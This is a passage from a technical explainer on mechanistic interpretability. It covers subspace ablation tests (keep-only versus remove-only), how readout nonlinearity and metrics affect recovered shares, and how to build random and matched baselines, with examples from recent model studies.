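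*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's medical example of the same pattern. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, and then the drug and the proteins attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, although the treatment works.

### Why the two shares sum to 1 for a linear readout

The first two sums in the table are both 1, and this holds for every linear readout. If we add the formulas for the two edited states, the terms containing UUᵀ cancel:

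$$h_{\text{keep}} + h_{\text{remove}} = h + \mu$$

A linear readout has the form f(h) = w·h + c, where w is a fixed vector and c a constant. Applying it to both sides gives

$$f(h_{\text{keep}}) + f(h_{\text{remove}}) = f(h) + f(\mu)$$

If we subtract 2f(μ) from both sides and divide by f(h) − f(μ), the left side becomes the sum of the two recovered shares and the right side becomes 1. The derivation works for any subspace and any reference point, as long as the intact state and the reference have different scores.

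For other readouts, the sum differs from 1 by an amount that depends on the *interaction* between the two parts:

$$\text{sum of shares} = 1 - \frac{f(h)-f(h_{\text{keep}})-f(h_{\text{remove}})+f(\mu)}{f(h)-f(\mu)}$$

For min(1, a + b), the numerator is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the sum is 2. For a × b, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the sum is 0. A sum above 1 indicates redundancy, because each part can achieve some of what the other can. A sum below 1 indicates that both parts are needed together.

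One share can exceed 1 without any redundancy. With the readout 3a − 2b, keep-only recovers 3 and remove-only recovers −2, which still sum to 1. Keep-only recovers more than the full readout because it deletes the complement, which lowered the readout. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* similarly explains its recovery of 1.05 by saying that the deleted features were probably interfering. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a corresponding rule for interchange interventions, which holds approximately when the readout is close to linear over the change.

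The rule has an older counterpart in statistics. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, considers a training programme that raises students' exam pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. Keeping only the homework route, by having students do the extra homework without the programme, would raise the rate by 3.5 points, or 7.6% of the total. Removing only that route, by having students take the programme but do their usual homework, would raise it by 32 points, or 69.6%. The two shares add up to 77.2%. The other 22.8% appears only when students take the programme and do the extra homework, because homework helps more when they are in the programme.

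Pearl concludes that homework is sufficient for 7.6% of the gain, but that 30.4% of the gain disappears without it. Both numbers measure how much homework explains, and in a linear model they would be equal.

Normalisation can make a model look redundant when its readout is otherwise linear. Suppose the toy model applies RMSNorm before computing a + b. RMSNorm leaves the intact state (1, 1) unchanged, so it scores 2. Keep-only gives (1, 0), which RMSNorm rescales to (1.41, 0), for a score of 1.41 and a share of 0.71. Remove-only also recovers 0.71. The two shares sum to 1.41 even though neither coordinate duplicates the other. If the experimenter reuses the RMSNorm denominator from the intact run, both shares return to 0.5.

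### Accuracy and other thresholded scores

The sum rule requires a score that rises in proportion to the readout. Accuracy doesn't rise this way, because each answer counts as either right or wrong. Suppose the readout is (a + b)/2 and the model answers correctly whenever the readout exceeds 0.4. Both interventions leave the readout at 0.5, so accuracy stays at 100% under both, and the coordinates look redundant. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, the same readout of 0.5 gives zero accuracy under both, and the coordinates look jointly necessary.

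Using probabilities also distorts the shares, though more mildly. Suppose the *logit difference* (the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one) is 4 in the intact model, 2 after either intervention and 0 at the reference. Each intervention then recovers half of the logit difference, and the two shares sum to 1. If there are only two possible answers, the corresponding probabilities of the right answer are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. Measured by probability, each intervention recovers 79%, and the shares sum to 1.58.

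Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for this reason. Components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a linear function of that stream, apart from the final normalisation. But an edit that breaks the model tends to bring all the scores closer together, which looks like an improvement if the model originally scored the wrong answer above the right one. They therefore recommend checking the individual scores as well. They accept accuracy for a final check of whether a proposed component can do the task, since getting the right answer is what matters there.

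Accuracy also has a chance level. On questions with two possible answers, a model that has lost all relevant information still gets about half right. If a model normally scores 100% and scores 75% after keep-only, the recovered share is therefore 0.5, because 75% is halfway between chance and the normal score.

### The four outcomes

If we simplify each result to "survives" or "fails", there are four possible combinations.

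| Keep-only | Remove-only | Toy readout | Simplest interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Fails | a | The subspace is enough and the complement is not | Training produced the keep-only result, and removal did general damage |
| Survives | Survives | min(1, a + b) | Either part is enough | Removal left the information readable elsewhere |
| Fails | Fails | a × b | The behaviour needs both parts | Both edits damaged the model |
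| Fails | Survives | b | The behaviour depends on the complement | The model uses the subspace together with the complement, but has a substitute |

The readout (a + b)/2 can fall in different rows, depending on where the experimenter sets the threshold between survival and failure. This is a good reason to report the two shares as well.

Averaging over many inputs can also put a model in the wrong row. For example, the readout might be min(1, a + b) on half of the inputs and a × b on the other half. Each intervention then recovers 0.5 on average, the same as for (a + b)/2, although no single input gives 0.5. To notice this, researchers have to run both tests on every input and record each input's two results together.

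*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested both sufficiency and necessity in models that process images and text. The models had to name a capital, and the researchers intervened on directions for the country, an intermediate step. With one set of directions, restoring the selected components recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of examples. In about 70% of examples, they could restore the answer but failed the necessity test, as in min(1, a + b).

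### Faithfulness and completeness, denoising and noising

Research on *circuits* uses a similar pair of tests. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main criteria. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output on its own, which corresponds to keep-only. *Completeness* is whether the circuit includes every important path. Chen, Yang and colleagues test completeness by deleting the circuit and measuring how far performance falls, as in remove-only.

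Keep-only requires a clear definition of "everything else", which can be difficult to give for circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids measuring faithfulness because the complement of a single component is hard to define. A subspace doesn't have this problem, since its orthogonal complement at a given layer is exactly defined.

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of three types of gate, which match three of the toy readouts: AND (a × b), OR (min(1, a + b)) and ADDER (a sum of contributions). They prove that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically connected backup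 paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected paths for different functions that were all necessary.

If a model stores the same information twice, the smallest subspace that passes keep-only needs to contain only one copy. Removing that subspace may then not change the behaviour, because the other copy remains in the complement.

In activation patching, the two directions of the experiment are called *denoising* and *noising*. Both use a run on a normal prompt and a run on a *corrupted* prompt, which differs in a way that changes the answer. Denoising inserts normal values into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. Noising inserts corrupted values into the normal run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain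 it, and stress that neither result implies the other.

The formulas make the connection exact. If the reference μ is the corrupted run's state, keep-only becomes

$$h_{\text{corrupted}} + UU^\top(h_{\text{normal}}-h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

which is denoising of the subspace. Remove-only becomes the same expression with the two states exchanged, which is noising. The whole experiments match if the edit covers every position at one layer. If it covers only some positions, the others hold normal states in a keep-only test but corrupted states in denoising.

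The two pairs of tests differ mainly in what they hold constant. A corrupted prompt usually shares most of its content with the normal one, so patching tests only what differs between them. For example, if the normal prompt begins "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the corrupted one "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any component that establishes that the answer should be a country. Keep-only with a neutral average also deletes that shared information outside the subspace, so the subspace must carry more of what the behaviour needs.

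### A successful deletion does not reveal the rank

Deleting one direction can destroy a behaviour that depends on many. The readout a × b, for example, becomes zero if either a or b is set to zero. Similarly, a product of eight coordinates depends on all eight, but setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero. Destroying a behaviour by deleting one direction therefore doesn't show that the model implements it in one dimension.

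Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Confidence Manifold* about a subspace that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. They trained linear probes on the states of 11 models. The probes' AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, was 0.80 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. In the five models where they tested deleting the correctness direction, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

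They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection, but that the result "does not bound rank". For a variable with only two values, theory guarantees that deleting one suitably chosen direction can make every linear probe fail. A successful deletion therefore can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one. When they ran INLP, the first deletion caused the largest drop, which is also compatible with one dimension or several.

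"Necessary" here refers to what a probe can read. The deletion experiment doesn't measure whether the models need the direction to answer correctly. The evidence about behaviour comes from injection. In Qwen2-7B, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive injection lowered the error rate from 0.61 to 0.52. This shows that injection influences the answers, but again doesn't establish anything about rank.

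To estimate the rank, Cho and colleagues used distributed alignment search with subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions, swapping between correct and incorrect answers. Subspaces of one to five dimensions worked best, and in four of the five models 32 dimensions did worse than the best rank. They infer that at most five dimensions carry the effect in the models and layers tested. This bound depends on a trained subspace, and the training itself may have produced some of the effect.

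Keep-only can give a similar upper limit. If a behaviour survives when only k dimensions remain, then k dimensions are enough with that reference point. If it fails with k − 1 dimensions, that is weaker evidence that all k are needed, because the search may have missed a better subspace of rank k − 1.

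## Random-direction baselines

A model that fails a task after a remove-only intervention might also have failed after losing other directions. To check this, researchers repeat the intervention with randomly drawn directions and compare the results. But at low rank, this baseline is so easy to beat that beating it proves little, and at high rank, removing random directions may itself break the model.

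### The null hypothesis

A *null hypothesis* is the unremarkable explanation that an experiment is designed to rule out. For remove-only, it should be that deleting any k directions in the same place would have done as much harm. For keep-only, it should be that keeping any k directions would have preserved as much of the behaviour. "Deleting these directions does nothing" is the wrong null hypothesis because, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out, features share directions, so deleting any subspace destroys some information.

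For a fair comparison, researchers must intervene on the random subspace exactly as they do on the learned one, using the same layers, token positions, reference point and prompts. If they tried several settings for the learned subspace and reported the best result, they must do the same for the random subspace.

### Drawing a random subspace

One can draw a random direction by taking d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and dividing the resulting vector by its length. Before the division, the vector's probability density depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely. Drawing the numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 would make directions towards the corners of a cube more likely.

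Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, drew random directions from a normal distribution as controls for directions that make a model decline to answer. In Qwen3-4B, which has d = 2,560 dimensions, the dot product of a random direction with a learned one was about 0 ± 0.02, matching the theoretical typical size of 1/√d ≈ 0.02. In a space with this many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to any direction chosen in advance.

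One can draw k directions at once by filling a d × k matrix with normal random numbers and applying a QR decomposition, which splits the matrix into a product QR, where the columns of Q are orthonormal. *Rotation Invariant Householder Parameterization for Bayesian PCA* (2019) points out that this makes every set of k orthonormal directions equally likely only if the decomposition is unique. Normally it isn't, because reversing the sign of a column of Q and the matching row of R leaves their product unchanged. *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups* shows that the arbitrary choice of signs in standard software distorts the distribution, and gives a correction.

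The sign correction matters if one injects the columns individually. It doesn't affect keep-only or remove-only, because they use only UUᵀ, which stays the same when a column changes sign: (−u)(−u)ᵀ = uuᵀ.

### How much of a state a random subspace holds

The *energy* of a state h in a subspace is the share of its squared length that lies there, ‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖². To find the average for random subspaces, imagine drawing a complete set of d random orthonormal directions. By Pythagoras, the squared amounts of h along them add up to ‖h‖². Since the draw favours none of them, each has the same expected squared amount, ‖h‖²/d. A subspace of rank k contains k of these directions, so

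$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|U^\top h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}\right] = \frac{k}{d}$$

For rank 2 in a 4,096-dimensional state, this is 2/4,096, or about 0.05%. With a zero reference point, the two random interventions leave these shares of the squared length on average:

| Dimensions of the state | Rank | After random keep-only | After random remove-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 768 | 256 | 33% | 67% |
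| 128 | 8 | 6% | 94% |
| 128 | 32 | 25% | 75% |
| 128 | 100 | 78% | 22% |

The same fraction applies to performance if the readout is linear. The average of the matrix UUᵀ over random subspaces is k/d times the identity matrix, so random keep-only recovers k/d of the readout on average and random remove-only recovers 1 − k/d.

At rank 2, a random remove-only test changes the state by only about 2% of its length and usually does almost no harm. To beat it, a learned subspace only has to do some harm when deleted. A random keep-only test has the opposite problem. It deletes nearly everything that depends on the prompt, so the model usually fails, and a learned subspace only has to preserve something. (Random keep-only runs can still differ a good deal from one another, as they do in mnestic probing.)

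Some learned subspaces fail even this easy comparison. *ORION* (2026) studied transformers trained with extra supervision on a task's underlying state. Its criterion, set in advance, was that deleting a probe's rank-8 subspace should do more damage than deleting a random one. The intact model gave exactly the right answer 88.2% of the time. Deleting the probe's subspace did not lower this accuracy, while deleting a random subspace lowered it by 0.5 percentage points, so the criterion was not met.

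Jiang found something similar in two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). Deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one in 10 of 12 layers of Pythia-160M and 22 of 24 layers of Mamba-130M. It clearly did more damage only in the last two or three layers.

### Matching the energy

A model's states vary much more in some directions than in others. In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate carries almost all the variance. Subspaces of the same rank k can therefore hold very different shares of the variance, whereas each would hold k/d if the states varied equally in all d dimensions. A learned subspace may hold many times more variance than a typical random one, and deleting it may do more damage only because it removes more variance.

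The study of *ORION* also deleted the eight directions along which the states varied most, which lowered performance by 15 percentage points. Deleting eight dimensions can therefore harm that model, even though deleting random directions had little effect.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows how a random baseline can make a subspace look more specific than it is. The study deleted rank-10 subspaces fitted to distinguish languages, then measured how well an existing probe could still identify the language. In Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GLM, the probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%, while deleting random subspaces of the same rank left it at 100%. But deleting principal components fitted without language labels also reduced accuracy substantially. The random baseline ruled out the possibility that deleting any ten directions would lower accuracy, but not the possibility that deleting any ten high-variance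 directions would.

The study of emergent misalignment acknowledges the same limitation. Its learned subspace had rank 4 or less in a 5,120-dimensional state. A random subspace of that rank would hold at most about 0.08% of the state's squared length, and the learned one held much more. The random control therefore couldn't distinguish the importance of those particular directions from that of any directions the model uses heavily.

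One of Jiang's two uses of energy is to check whether a deletion can be interpreted. If the probe's direction carries less than three times the variance of a random direction, Jiang treats the deletion result as uninterpretable, because the deletion may have removed too little to matter. Most directions in the study passed, with tens of times the variance of a random direction. Pretrained Mamba's parity direction failed, averaging 1.0 times and never exceeding 2.4 times.

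For a stricter baseline, Jiang draws 10,000 random directions and keeps the 200 whose variance is closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for a match within 20%. Across all 32 combinations tested, deleting a matched direction reduced relative accuracy by at most 0.004, on a scale where 1 is the model's normal accuracy and 0 is chance. But on a bracket-matching task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third. Jiang concludes that such damage comes from the particular direction and not from the amount of variance deleted.

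However, the more energy a direction has, the harder it is to find a match among uniform draws. Even if all the variance lay along a single line, the case in which random directions differ most in energy, fewer than 1% of them would have more than seven times the average energy, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 would have more than twenty times. Jiang widens the 20% band when too few candidates fall inside it, so the controls for the highest-energy directions may hold less variance than the directions they are meant to match.

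Researchers can instead draw random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the states, so that directions in which the states vary more are more likely to come up. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain their own answers, uses this as one of its controls. Such controls can capture far more energy than the learned subspace. In Qwen3-8B, nearly every draw would point along the one dominant coordinate, although Kean and Boix-Adsera's successful subspaces barely overlap with it. Whichever method researchers use, they should report the energy of the controls next to that of the learned subspace.

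### Random removal at high rank

As the rank rises, random removal stops being harmless. Jiang's bracket task shows this clearly. A small model reads a sequence of brackets and reports how deeply they are nested at each position, with 11 possible answers. The state has only 128 dimensions, and Jiang removes up to 100 of them, either directions found by INLP or random ones. The results, as losses of relative accuracy, are:

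| Model | Random, rank 32 | INLP, rank 32 | Random, rank 100 | INLP, rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.038 | 0.829 | 0.586 | 0.932 |
| Mamba | 0.032 | 0.564 | 0.307 | 0.699 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.010 | 0.672 | 0.354 | 0.850 |
| LSTM | 0.281 | 0.571 | 0.631 | 0.857 |
| GRU | 0.140 | 0.726 | 0.641 | 0.904 |

Deleting 100 INLP directions from the transformer lowers performance by 0.932, compared with 0.829 for 32 directions. The larger drop isn't stronger evidence, because the drop from deleting random directions rises much faster, from 0.038 to 0.586, and the difference between the two shrinks from 0.79 to 0.35. Jiang therefore compares models at rank 32. Even at that rank, the claim is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU (two older recurrent architectures), because deleting random directions already lowers their performance by 0.281 and 0.140.

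Deleting many random directions does not always do much harm. When the same kind of transformer tracked parity, deleting an average of 96 random directions out of 128 lowered the score by only 0.001. Parity has two possible answers, so an imprecise value may be enough, whereas nesting depth needs a more precise one. The two tasks also differ in Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions. Deleting 256 random directions lowered the bracket score by 0.418, but Jiang's random control for parity lowered the parity score by only 0.024. The k/d formula predicts how much of the state a deletion removes, but it does not predict the resulting drop in task performance.

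INLP makes this problem common because it stops only when no linear probe beats chance. On the bracket task, it reached Jiang's limit of 100 directions before that happened in all five models. If a researcher compares two models at the ranks where INLP stops, the model with the higher rank will tend to show more damage for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### How many random draws are enough

Suppose an experimenter draws n random subspaces, and b of them do at least as much damage as the learned one. The p-value, the probability of a result this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is

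$$p = \frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

If the learned subspace were itself a random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked by damage alongside n random subspaces. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(n + 1), so p can never be smaller than that, however large the effect. The smallest possible p is 0.5 with one random draw, 0.05 with 19, and 0.01 with 99. Jiang uses 500, which gives a minimum of about 0.002.

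Some software computes b/n instead, which gives p = 0 whenever no random draw does as well. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), warn about this for permutation tests, which shuffle data instead of drawing subspaces. They estimate that published p-values from such tests are usually too small by about 1/n. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the added 1s by showing that they disappear if one counts the unshuffled result among the draws.

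Testing many layers or concepts requires more draws, because some results will look significant by chance and correcting for this means using a stricter threshold. Jiang ran eight main tests and used the Holm procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8. Getting a p-value that low takes at least 159 draws. More draws don't help if the baseline is too easy to beat. If deleting a random direction does nothing, deleting the learned direction can do more damage than all 500 random draws even when that damage is trivial.

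Many studies use far fewer random draws. The study of emergent misalignment drew one random subspace and reused it in three fine-tuning runs, so its three results measure how much training varies but not how much random subspaces vary. Itai and colleagues averaged their main results over three generation runs but ran the random control once.

A single random direction can be a misleading baseline. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how models distinguish an object's real colour from its colour in a painting or a belief, for example. Injecting a direction meant to move Qwen2.5-3B towards the alternative colour changed 48% of its answers. In three runs of the same protocol with one random direction each, the share of changed answers ranged from 2% to 57%. A comparison with only one of these random directions could therefore have shown a large effect or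 none, depending on which was drawn.

They then drew 20 random directions and used whichever injection strength worked best for each, as they had for the learned direction. The random directions changed between 16% and 58% of the answers, averaging 40%. Since the learned direction's 48% is well inside that range, they concluded that it did no better than chance. Injection can push a state much further than deleting one direction does, so the spread for low-rank removal may be smaller.

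The variation between random draws also depends on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which deletes attention heads instead of directions, first used a single random set of heads and later repeated the control with eight more. The results stayed within about 1 percentage point of one another in OLMo 1B but spanned about 12 points in OLMoE 1B-7B, and in Pythia 1B they depended mostly on which random heads were chosen. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* considers one draw adequate when the random effect is small and goes in one direction, but a researcher needs several draws to know whether that is the case.

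Srivastav found that random injections had almost no effect on the output language of Qwen 3.5-2B but caused partial drift in Llama-3.2-1B when injected into its late layers. Finding little effect in one model therefore doesn't remove the need to run the control in another.

### A control that visibly acts

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct unedited, with a learned direction removed, and with a random direction removed. The prompts were requests for something mildly at odds with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. On some prompts, the model responded with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The learned direction was the average state on those prompts minus the average state on the rest, measured at layer 40 just before the response began.

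Jalal-Kamali divided 100 prompts into halves, learned the direction on one half and tested it on the other, and then exchanged the halves. Each deletion covered all 80 layers. The number of clarifying questions in each set of 50 responses was:

| Condition | First test half | Second test half |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21 | 23 |
| Random direction deleted | 19 | 23 |
| Learned direction deleted | 9 | 5 |

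The random deletion changed the text of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, but the number of clarifying questions stayed about the same. The model always chose its most likely next token, so the changes in wording must have come from the deletion rather than chance.

A random deletion that changes the wording of responses but not the behaviour is more informative than one that changes nothing. If every response had stayed identical, the deletion might have been too small to have an effect, or a software error might have prevented it from running. Because the wording changed, we know that the deletion reached the output and that it was large enough to alter most responses without altering the behaviour.

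The result doesn't show that the two deletions were equally disruptive. Even a tiny edit can produce a different response, because changing one token can change everything after it. Deleting the learned direction altered all 50 responses in both halves. Jalal-Kamali also describes the random direction as having "equal norm", meaning equal length, but that doesn't make the deletions equal in size, because the size of a deletion depends on how much of the state lies along the direction. In this 8,192-dimensional state, a random direction accounts for only 0.012% of the state's squared length on average.

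There was also only one random direction for each half. The reported p-values of 0.004 and 0.0000076 come from comparing the same prompts with and without the learned direction. They show that deleting the learned direction changed the behaviour on those prompts, but not that this direction is unusual compared with random ones. A test of that second claim cannot give a p-value below 0.5 with only one random direction.

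A stronger version of the test uses a control that does a similar amount of general damage. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies how models correct themselves while researchers inject a direction into their states. The researchers deleted 26 latents (individual features of the state) associated with self-correction, then three random sets of 26 that were active about as often and as strongly. The targeted and random deletions had similar effects on the score of the model's first attempt. But the rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8% after the targeted deletion and did not change significantly after the random ones (4.2%). General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop.

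### Controls that exclude more

A random direction differs from a learned one in many ways besides its relation to the concept. Stronger controls match the learned subspace on more of these properties, so each rules out a more specific alternative explanation.

| Control | Alternative explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Uniform random directions | Deleting any k directions has this effect |
| Energy-matched directions | Deleting any k directions with this much variance has this effect |
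| Subspace learned from shuffled labels | The fitting method finds such directions whatever the labels |
| Subspace learned for another concept | Deleting the directions of any real concept has this effect |
| Subspace from an independently trained model | Directions learned for this task have this effect in any model that can do it |

**Shuffled labels.** Researchers shuffle the labels across the training examples, learn a subspace in the usual way and then delete it. The data, method and rank stay the same, but the labels no longer carry information about the concept. *What Would Falsify It?* considers this a stricter test than its covariance-matched directions, and finds that this was the control that separated real effects from spurious ones.

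How much stricter a shuffled-label control is than a random direction drawn with the covariance of the states depends on the method. For a difference of class means, shuffling the labels divides the states into two random groups. The difference between the groups' means is approximately a random draw with that covariance, so the two controls nearly coincide. A method that searches more extensively, such as one that trains directly on the model's output, can find directions from shuffled labels that no simple random draw would produce.

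Shuffling can also change more than intended. *What Would Falsify It?* studies multiple-choice questions in which a cue points to one of the options. Shuffling the options separately for every question produced many more distinct option pairs than the real training data contained, so the shuffled and real subspaces came from data with different structures. The study reports this difference but does not remove it.

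**Another concept.** Deleting the subspace for any real concept might do more damage than deleting one learned from shuffled labels, which represents nothing in particular. A fairer baseline is a subspace learned for a different concept with the same method and rank. Steele and colleagues give an example, although it uses interchange instead of deletion. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule in which blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. Swapping a subspace trained to control the reported colour changed the colour every time but never the recipient. Swapping one trained to control the recipient changed the recipient every time, and the colour in 32% of cases.

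The choice of the other concept matters because related concepts may share directions. Itai and colleagues learned separate directions for refusing ambiguous questions, questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and harmful requests. The dot products between the most effective directions were 0.09 to 0.19, several times the 0.02 typical of random directions. Injecting the direction for missing knowledge or harmful requests also affected the other two kinds of refusal. So if a control direction for another concept has an effect, the method may produce disruptive directions for any concept, or the two concepts may share part of a mechanism. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by choosing a concept with no obvious connection to the behaviour.

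**An independently trained model.** *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) compared several of these controls in one-layer transformers with 128-dimensional states. The models learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, in two artificial languages with entirely different tokens for the same numbers. For each language, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the states for each possible answer and took the eight directions along which these averages varied most.

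They then tested each language after deleting one of four subspaces: its own, the other language's, the same language's from a separately trained model, or a random one. They used the tested language's average state as the reference point, repeated the random deletion with five draws, and ran everything on 20 models. The losses of accuracy at the last layer were:

| Deleted subspace | Models that learned only addition | Models that learned addition and maximum |
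|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Other language | 0.989 | 0.979 |
| Same language, separately trained model | 0.001 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.001 | 0.234 |

Deleting the other language's directions did almost as much damage as deleting the language's own, which is strong evidence that the two languages rely on shared directions within one model. The control with directions from a separately trained model rules out the possibility that any competent model's answer directions would have had the same effect.

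This control behaved like a random subspace. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the answer subspaces of two separately trained addition models overlapped by 0.216, compared with 0.211 for random pairs. (The random score isn't close to zero because it averages cosines. Their squares average k/d = 8/128 = 0.0625, and the square root of that is 0.25.) Separately trained models are unlikely to store the same information along the same directions, so this control added little to the random one here. It would be a stricter test for models that start from the same weights, such as two fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model.

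Even a low-rank baseline needs measuring. A random rank-8 subspace holds only 6% of a state's squared length on average, but in the models that also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, deleting one lowered accuracy by 0.234, with a standard deviation of 0.214 between models. Deleting the other language's directions lowered accuracy by 0.979. Without the random baseline, a researcher would have attributed that whole loss to those particular directions, although deleting arbitrary ones accounts for almost a quarter of it.

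## When removing does harm

If removing a learned subspace lowers a model's score on a task far more than removing random subspaces of the same rank, the directions in that subspace matter more to the task than typical directions do. But they may matter just as much to everything else the model does, as in Wang's experiment on Pythia-6.9B. To connect a subspace with one particular behaviour, researchers also have to measure how removing it affects other behaviours.

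### Selectivity and double dissociation

A removal is *selective* if it harms the target behaviour but not comparable behaviours. Raw drops in accuracy can be misleading because tasks differ in their normal scores and in chance accuracy. Kean and Boix-Adsera therefore report the recovered share of accuracy, with chance as the zero point. On one of their tasks, where guessing gives 0.5, Qwen3-8B scores 0.736 and Gemma-4-12B scores 0.989. A fall of ten percentage points would remove 42% of Qwen's above-chance accuracy but only 20% of Gemma's.

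A comparison task also needs a starting score well above chance, so that removal can lower it. Qwen scores 0.540 on their visual-pattern puzzles, where chance is again 0.5, so we could learn nothing from an unchanged score after removal. And the task has to require the ability it is supposed to test. In an early version of their deduction task, every false statement mentioned a category that was absent from the premises, so checking whether the word had appeared gave the right answer on all 800 items. Qwen scored 0.998 on that version and 0.736 after they fixed it. If they had kept the first version, a removal that left the score unchanged would have looked like evidence that deduction survived, although the model only needed to match words.

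Even with good comparison tasks, one task may be more fragile than the others, so that any general damage shows up there first. To rule this out, neuroscientists look for a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*). Fragility can't explain both results, because each task would have to be more fragile than the other.

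*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for individual neurons. Deleting the neurons most important for one language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors, but their reasoning remained largely sound. Deleting neurons for physical reasoning instead led the models to wrong conclusions, written in well-formed sentences.

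Looking only at neurons can also hide a double dissociation. Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks, including responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In one type of network, most units contributed to both of these tasks. Saha and colleagues scored each pair of removals with an index that rewards selective damage and penalises collateral damage. Deleting units scored 0.00, while deleting subspaces scored 0.37 if the subspaces had to be orthogonal and 0.47 if they didn't. The two tasks did use separate parts of the state, but those parts did not line up with units. (For language models, they tested whether each subspace groups similar sentences together, which is not a test of behaviour.)

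Remove-only and keep-only can provide a double dissociation with just one learned subspace, because the subspace serves as one region and its complement as the other. Remove-only should impair the target task and spare the comparison tasks, and keep-only should do the opposite.

### A subspace for logical arguments

Kean and Boix-Adsera report this pattern for logical inference. They wanted to know whether language models contain something similar to the human brain network that specialises in formal reasoning, which Kean and others had found earlier.

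Each of the 10,720 test items consists of a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model has to judge whether the conclusion follows. For example, if a desk is pink whenever it is cool, and the desk is pink, it does not follow that the desk is cool. The model answers 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Half the arguments are valid, and rules with and without a negation are equally common among valid and invalid arguments, so the word "not" in a rule doesn't predict the correct answer.

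They trained subspaces on the keep-only test at 15 depths in each model and at a range of ranks. They compared the intact and reduced models' next-token probabilities only at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so the training favours subspaces that preserve the choice between "1" and "2". Each search took 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step. The smallest rank that worked tended to fall with depth and reached two in the middle layers.

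The main results are for rank 2 at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and rank 1 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on three sets of new arguments was:

| Test arguments | Intact model | Subspace removed | Only subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content in familiar sentence patterns | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| New sentence patterns | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Nonsense words | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

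Removing one or two dimensions reduced the models' accuracy to chance, while keeping only those dimensions preserved nearly all of it. The effect also appeared with nonsense words, so it doesn't depend on familiar vocabulary or on whether a conclusion sounds plausible.

The comparison tasks showed the opposite pattern. They included factual questions from MMLU (a standard multiple-choice test), recalling words from a list, naming the ink colour of a colour word, and multiplying one-digit numbers. Removing the subspace left performance on these tasks largely unchanged, while keeping only the subspace reduced it to chance or below. A score can fall below chance because any reply other than a permitted answer counts as wrong.

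A model can become less certain and still choose the right answer, so mild damage may not lower its accuracy. To check for such damage, the researchers also compared the edited and intact models' next-token probabilities on an ordinary passage. Removal barely changed these probabilities, but keep-only changed them a great deal.

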